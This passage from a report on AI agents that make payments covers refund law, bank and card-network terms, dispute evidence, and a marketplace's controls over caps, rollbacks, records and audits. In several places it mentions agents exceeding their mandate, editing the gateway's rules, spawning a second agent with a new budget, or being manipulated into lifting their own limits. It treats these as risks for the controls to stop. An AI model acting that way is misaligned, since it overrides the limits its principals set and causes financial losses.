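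These refund rights don't help much when the agent had valid authority and chose Genoa. A payer can separately reclaim an authorised charge that the seller initiated if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. The customer would have trouble meeting the second condition because the $640 charge was under the $700 limit.

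UK customers may have additional protection in the fake hotel case. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers, up to £85,000, when a fraudster tricks them into sending a bank transfer within the country. The rules were written for deceived people and don't specify whether a deceived agent counts. They also don't cover card payments, which a booking website is more likely to take.

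The EU's new Payment Services Regulation won't soon change who bears the loss, because it still needs Parliament's vote and mostly won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. The political agreement on it would require refunds when a fraudster impersonates the customer's own bank, but that requirement wouldn't cover a payment to a fake hotel. Solicitors Journal finds no specific guidance on liability when an AI agent starts a payment. It lists agents that order too much, pay the wrong merchant or misread an instruction as likely sources of uncertainty.

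### What the banks' new terms say

While the law remains unsettled, US banks have addressed the question in their contracts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that from 24 November, requests submitted through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, adds that the customer is responsible even if the agent exceeds its mandate, and that the bank doesn't have to check the agent's authority. The customer must revoke that authority in time, keep proof of having done so and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson explained that customers can grant and revoke an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it.

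Under JPMorgan Chase's updated agreement, a customer who gives an agent access similarly authorises everything the agent does. Reports disagree on when the agreement takes effect: the National Law Review gives 1 January 2027, while More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* and Realtid both give 27 October 2026. The bank may have published the terms in October and given existing customers until January, but anyone disputing a payment made between those dates should check which version applied to them.

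JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* list AI agents designed to get around the bank's restrictions as a form of unauthorised entry to its systems. The bank may therefore not have authorised such an agent's visit, even though the agent's payments count as authorised by the customer. These positions are consistent because the permissions come from different parties, but a customer is unlikely to expect both.

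Citigroup's terms go further. According to More, if an AI tool leaks a customer's login, Citi may treat anything anyone does with it as authorised. Citi also says that, subject to applicable law, it has no duty to investigate whether an agent acted against the customer's instructions. TechRadar reports that customers take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

### Can a contract remove these rights?

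The banks' best argument is that their terms mostly repeat the law. Under Regulation E, consumers who give someone their login are already liable for that person's transfers until they notify the bank. On Goodwin's reading, the contract changes little in the case of the Genoa booking. The banks can also say that they never chose the agent, can't see its instructions and told customers not to share passwords, so the customer was better placed to prevent the mistake.

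The opposing argument starts from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. A bank can't make an unauthorised transfer authorised by relabelling it. The bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised, and under the official commentary it can't increase a consumer's liability for carelessness. It must also investigate errors that consumers report. In the EU, payment firms likewise can't contract out of the refund rules to a consumer's disadvantage, although they can agree different terms with many business customers.

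The law therefore seems likely to support only some of the terms. A bank can probably refuse to refund the Genoa booking if the customer gave the agent a password. Citi's clause on leaked logins looks much weaker, because a thief who steals a login from an AI company isn't the person the customer gave it to. Wells Fargo's demand for proof of revocation is also doubtful if the bank uses it to reject a claim from a customer who had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments.

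Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks in Realtid's report what happens if an agent carries on even though the customer can prove it received an order to stop. Under Regulation E, liability depends on when the bank learned that the customer had withdrawn the agent's permission. A customer who tells only the agent may remain liable for the next payment, so the safest course is to tell both the agent and the bank and change the password.

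The banks' own wording allows for these limits. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), an earlier version of the bank's terms, made customers solely responsible for a delegate's transactions, including unintended ones, "unless prohibited by applicable law". Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that such warnings don't automatically override federal consumer law. Lawyers expect the disagreement to lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. But a clear precedent may take years, because the Wells Fargo agreement requires private arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions.

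### What Visa and Mastercard ask of agent providers

Card networks can impose duties on agent providers through their rules. Goodwin reports that Visa requires a provider to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. For the hotel booking, the provider would have to record that the customer asked for Geneva and block any charge above $700. Enforcing the choice of city is harder, since a card payment may carry the booking site's location instead of the hotel's.

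Mastercard has issued rules or guidance on agents, according to Goodwin. It gives registered agents card tokens that make their purchases easier to trace but don't show whether the customer wanted a particular purchase, such as a stay in Genoa.

Compliance probably protects a provider from network fines, but a customer can still sue the provider for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority the customer gave.

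### The claim against the agent's provider

A provider that ignored the word "Geneva" would struggle to defend itself, because the customer stated that condition. Most disputes will probably concern conditions that nobody stated. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that matches every preference the user selected but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags, so the ticket is useless in practice. The user can argue that being able to catch the second flight was an implied condition. The provider can reply that nobody can list every condition in advance and that it followed the ones it received.

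US courts would decide a dispute over an agent's wrong payment under general contract and agency principles. Goodwin expects the result to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The provider's contract may also limit what the customer can recover. Similarly, Stripe's Link leaves users responsible for an agent's mistaken purchases.

Goodwin advises providers to state how much discretion the agent has when the user hasn't specified something, and to show the user any unfavourable terms before the agent pays. Asking the user to accept every merchant's terms would be safer, but it would make the product less attractive. Solicitors Journal suggests that contracts between the companies should state when an agent acts on a customer's behalf and how the companies share losses. It also recommends service guarantees that cover the model's behaviour as well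 as uptime.

A provider that tries to prevent losses can make itself more likely to need a licence, because US states license companies that receive or control other people's money in transit. Klungness and colleagues warn that a platform may attract closer scrutiny if it can pause or redirect payments, even if it built that power to stop fraud. A provider that only passes on the customer's instructions is less likely to need a licence, but it has fewer ways to stop the payment to the fake hotel.

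### Why the merchant may end up paying

If the customer disputes the Genoa charge with the credit card issuer and wins, the issuer credits the $640 and recovers it through the card network from the hotel's bank, which takes it from the hotel. If the dispute comes after the booking date, the hotel has also lost the chance to sell the room to someone else. The hotel bears these losses even though it did nothing wrong, while the agent's provider may not have to pay.

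Goodwin expects that some customers who dislike an agent's choice will claim they never accepted the purchase or that it wasn't as agreed. The official commentary to Regulation Z excludes complaints about the quality of something the consumer has accepted, but a customer can easily deny accepting a purchase they didn't see. If a merchant gets too many disputes, its payment processor can charge it penalties or close its account.

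A large hotel chain can require the agent platform by contract to cover losses from wrong payments, but a small hotel usually lacks the bargaining power. Merchants can also protect themselves through their customer terms. Black Enterprise reports that Target classifies purchases through AI agents as customer-authorised. This may help Target contest a claim that the agent had no authority, but not a claim that the goods never arrived.

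The fake hotel is different because the fraudster has probably emptied its account and disappeared. The bank that let the hotel accept cards then usually bears the loss, which gives the bank a strong reason to check new merchants.

### What each side has to prove

The same booking can produce several disputes, and a record that wins one may be irrelevant to another.

| Dispute | What it turns on | Most useful evidence |
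|---|---|---|
| Consumer and bank | Who started the payment, and whether the consumer had given them access | Login and token records; the date the consumer told the bank to stop |
| Business and bank | Whether the bank followed the agreed procedure | The signed agreement, the bank's log and any written limits |
| Cardholder and merchant | Whether the merchant delivered what the agent ordered | The order, the terms shown and proof of delivery or cancellation |
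| Customer and agent provider | Whether the agent followed the instruction and chose with reasonable care | The original request, the approved limits and the options the agent saw |

A bank's records are strong evidence of what it received. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (March 2026 version) makes its records of a customer's instructions "binding and conclusive" unless there is an obvious error. But those records would show only an instruction to pay $640 to a hotel, not that the customer had asked for a hotel in Geneva, so the customer needs to keep the original request.

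According to Goodwin, a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough evidence for the provider, which needs to show what the customer reviewed and authorised, and when. AP2's signed mandates and receipts could supply much of this evidence, but Klungness and colleagues note that such records are untested before courts and regulators. A mandate for "hotel, up to $700" would help the provider more than the customer because it leaves out the city. A customer who wants a hotel in Geneva should check that the mandate includes the city before approving it.

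## Governing limits, changes and records

In a dispute over a wrong payment, the company can use only the limits it set and the records it kept. Both depend on decisions made months earlier, so the marketplace (whose figures are again invented) has to assign those decisions to particular people.

### Who decides what

| Decision | Who makes it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's purpose and access | Its owner, a named manager in the team that uses it | Access ends unless the owner renews it every six months |
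| The risk tier of a call | The payment-risk manager | Agent owners can object but can't overrule |
| Raising a cap | The agent's owner proposes, and treasury approves | The new cap starts on a fixed date |
| Lowering a cap | The owner or treasury | Effective from the next call |
| Releasing a held payment | A reviewer in payment operations | Never the person who requested the payment or added the payee |
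| Stopping all payments | The treasury manager or head of security on duty | Restarting takes two people |
| Changing the gateway's code | One engineer writes the change, and another approves it | Neither can edit the payment records |

If an agent's owner leaves the company, the gateway should pause the agent until another manager accepts it.

The refunds team benefits from a higher cap every day, because buyers complain less and fewer refunds wait for review. A cap that is too high causes a loss only occasionally, and the loss appears in treasury's accounts, so even an honest refunds team is likely to underestimate the risk. Treasury has the opposite bias, because it gets the blame for losses and rarely hears from buyers waiting for money. Treasury should have to answer each request for a higher cap within five working days and give its reasons, and the finance director should settle disagreements.

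A one-person business can't divide the work this way. If its bank offers a 24-hour delay on any increase in limits, the owner has time to reconsider, and a thief with the owner's phone has to wait a day.

No agent should be able to change its own authority, because an attacker who manipulated it could remove its limits. Blocking tier 4 calls prevents an agent from doing this directly, but a coding agent might still be able to edit the gateway's rules, or an invoice agent might be able to create a second agent with a new budget. An agent may draft a request for a higher limit, but a person should submit it, using figures from the gateway's records.

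### Raising the refund cap from $100 to $250

The gateway holds every refund above $100, and the refunds team wants to raise that limit to $250. The team's written request gives the reason, the exact change and the expected benefit. About 600 refunds a day, averaging $160, fall between the two amounts, and reviewing them at $5 each costs $3,000 a day.

The team next gathers test evidence by comparing the agent's proposals with the decisions staff already make on all of these refunds. In 30 days the agent made 18,000 proposals and got two wrong, so the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.035%. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, review is worth its cost only when the error rate exceeds 5 ÷ (160 × 0.7), or about 4.5%. Considering average losses alone, the case for the higher cap is very strong.

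Treasury, as the independent approver, also has to consider a repeated fault. The refund call is in tier 2 on the assumption that such a fault would issue 200 wrong refunds of $40 each. At $250 each, those refunds would cost $50,000, which is above the tier's $10,000 ceiling. The larger refunds would therefore move to tier 3 and still need a person's approval, so the team would gain nothing.

Treasury therefore approves a narrower change. The gateway may release a refund between $100 and $250 only if the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. These refunds may total no more than $2,000 in any 24 hours, which keeps the combined worst case at $10,000. About 12 of the 600 daily refunds will go through automatically, and staff will check each one afterwards.

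The marketplace usually doubles a cap after every 60 clean days. Following that rule here would take a year to cover all 600 refunds and cost about $840,000 in reviews, far more than the $50,000 fault the reviews are meant to prevent. Treasury agrees instead to rescore the call after the first 60 days. If the warehouse check has worked, Treasury can raise the total in one step and keep checking the larger refunds at random, since thieves may start sending fraudulent returns of $240.

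The new policy, version 42, goes live at 10:00 on Monday 8 February 2027, after the Christmas returns and while both teams are at work. The company makes no other change to the refund agent that week, so the new policy is the likely cause of any new error.

Before the release, staff practise the rollback in a test account. One refund without a returned parcel, or two wrong refunds in a week, will trigger a rollback to version 41. The treasury manager on duty can order the rollback alone. Refunds that the gateway has approved but not yet sent then go through the old checks, but a rollback can't recover money already sent.

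A change of model, prompt or tool follows the same steps, with tests suited to its risks. Rolling back a model can be harder, because the provider may have withdrawn the old version, and a prompt written for the new model may work badly with the old one. The marketplace should store the model version, prompt and tool descriptions together as one numbered release, and check that the old release still runs before switching.

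### A record that can rebuild the decision

For the packaging supplier's $8,400 invoice, the payment record would contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The finance manager's instruction to pay invoices when due, with its date |
| Mandate | Its identifier, terms and the amount left under each cap at that moment |
| Versions | The model, prompt, tool descriptions, gateway policy and tier list in use |
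| Source data | The invoice as received, the purchase order and the supplier's details as they stood then |
| Checks | The input, result and time of each check, including any that didn't answer |
| Human decision | Who decided, what the screen showed and why, or the rule that made review unnecessary |
| Settlement result | The idempotency key, the bank's reference, the final status and any later return or complaint |

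Records can easily omit the supplier's details as they stood at the time of the call. If the register keeps only the current bank account, nobody can later tell whether the gateway compared the invoice with the right one. Held and denied calls need records too, because they may be the only trace of an attack. The gateway should write the first part of the record before it sends the payment, and hold the payment if it can't write the record.

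The company has to keep the agent's output because an investigator can reproduce the gateway's decision from the stored inputs, but not necessarily the agent's decision. That output includes the agent's explanation, which may not describe the real cause of its choice. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace.

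To make tampering visible, the marketplace can put a hash of the previous record into each new one:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the new record, H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash. Changing one old record changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest hash each day to an outside party, such as its auditor. The chain doesn't prove that a record was true when the gateway wrote it. Testing that requires comparing the record with bank statements and invoices.

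How long to keep the records depends on the law and on how long people can bring claims. In England, someone can usually sue for breach of contract for six years, but UK and EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The marketplace might keep the main decision fields for seven years but delete routine emails and prompts after two, unless somebody has disputed the payment. The drawback of deleting emails early is that nobody can then check whether the agent misread them.

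If the chain contains only hashes of the emails, staff can delete an email without breaking the chain. As with AP2's signed orders, each hash should include a random value, which staff delete along with the email. The log should never contain passwords or working payment tokens, and few people should have access to it. Suppliers also have data protection duties. Freshfields notes that a supplier processing data for another company may take on primary liability if it exceeds its authority.

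### What supervisors expect

Most of the current documents are advisory, and none appears to require a person to approve every payment an agent makes.

Singapore has the most specific guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May with case studies on third-party agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* explains that the framework also recommends dividing responsibility among decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams.

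The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that institutions should meet the first expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. The first phase includes an inventory of AI systems, their approved uses and the people accountable for them, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The 2025 draft guidelines also covered audit trails, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

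SAFR, a separate white paper from MAS and industry, proposes a design that closely resembles the marketplace's gateway more than the other proposals do. Checkpoints between an agent's decision and its execution would verify and record each action, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so a bank can't treat it as a compliance standard. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that MAS also plans a sandbox for corporate treasury in which companies set their agents' mandates and banks set the controls. The banks' controls would give the marketplace a second set of limits, which its own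 staff couldn't raise.

In the US, FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists agents that act without human approval or beyond their authority among the risks. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes FINRA's advice to log prompts and outputs and to track which model version a firm used and when. According to the consultancy iason, firms exploring agents should also consider restricting the agents' access and tracking their actions. FINRA's report adds no new rules, but brokers' existing duties to supervise their business remain binding.

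The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies binding rules that predate payment agents. Senior managers remain responsible for AI risks in their areas, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Freshfields suggests that protecting customers could sometimes mean restricting agents' access altogether. It also considers end-to-end records essential, though this is a legal interpretation rather than a specific FCA rule on agent logs. Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance on senior managers' accountability for AI.

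US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is expected to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC says generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance". The guidance may therefore cover a bank's conventional fraud-scoring model but not the agent that proposes the payment. Leung (2026), in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, describes the guidance as explicitly non-enforceable and expects a separate request for information on AI.

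| Document | Status | Human approval | Access limits | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework | Advisory | For high-stakes or irreversible actions | Least privilege and approved services | Planning and reasoning, for verification |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations, without the force of law | Human oversight in proportion to risk | Stronger controls where risk is higher; autonomy counts towards risk | Inventory and monitoring; audit trails in the draft |
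| FINRA 2026 report | Advisory | Lack of approval listed as a risk | Restrictions and guardrails to consider | Prompts, outputs, model versions and agents' actions |
| FCA rules | Binding on regulated firms | No general rule for each agent payment | Depends on the risk to customers | No agent-specific standard |
| US model-risk guidance | Advisory | Agents excluded | Agents excluded | Agents excluded |

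### How an auditor tests the controls

The auditor who tests the gateway shouldn't have helped build it. The auditor should sample payments from bank statements, because the gateway's log doesn't include payments that bypassed the gateway. A random sample of 60 payments has about a 95% chance of including a failure if a control fails on 5% of payments, but only a 6% chance if it fails on 1 in 1,000. The auditor should therefore add riskier payments, such as those just below a threshold or those made soon after a change of bank details.

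For each payment, the auditor applies the policy version in force at the time to the stored inputs. If the result differs from the original decision, the record is incomplete, the software didn't work as written, or somebody overrode it. A script can run this check on all 200,000 calls in a day, leaving the auditor to judge what fixed code can't, such as whether the packaging ever arrived.

The auditor then uses an agent's credential in a test account to attempt prohibited calls, such as raising the agent's own cap, paying an unapproved account and bypassing the gateway to contact the bank. Each attempt should fail and leave a record. The auditor also has to confirm that the test account uses the same policy and permissions as the live system, because otherwise the test proves little about that system.

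Finally, the auditor lists all the operations that the agents' live credentials can reach and compares them with the tier list. Nobody has scored the risk of an operation that is missing from the tier list, and an entry for an operation that no longer exists suggests that nobody has been updating the list. Comparing the caps in force with the approved requests would also show whether someone had raised the refund cap to $250 without treasury's conditions.

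### What the board should receive

MAS expects boards and senior management to oversee AI risk but doesn't require a dedicated AI committee. A short quarterly report could give the marketplace's board these figures:

| Measure | Invented result | Reason to ask questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most that agents can spend in a day | $150,000, against normal spending of $60,000 | The gap grows without a business reason |
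| Losses from wrong payments after recovery, including other people's | $38,000 | Losses exceed the board's limit or come from one fault |
| Correct payments delayed past their deadline | 420 | Buyers or sellers repeatedly wait for money |
| Planted errors caught by reviewers | 70% | The rate falls |
| Time to stop all payments in the latest drill | 7 minutes | It exceeds the 10-minute target |
| Limits loosened without full approval | 1 | Any result above zero |

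The board should see losses and delays together, because managers can reduce either one by letting the other grow. The board also has to decide how much the company can afford to lose in a day. If that amount is $100,000, a company-wide cap of $150,000 is too high, even if agents have never come close to it.
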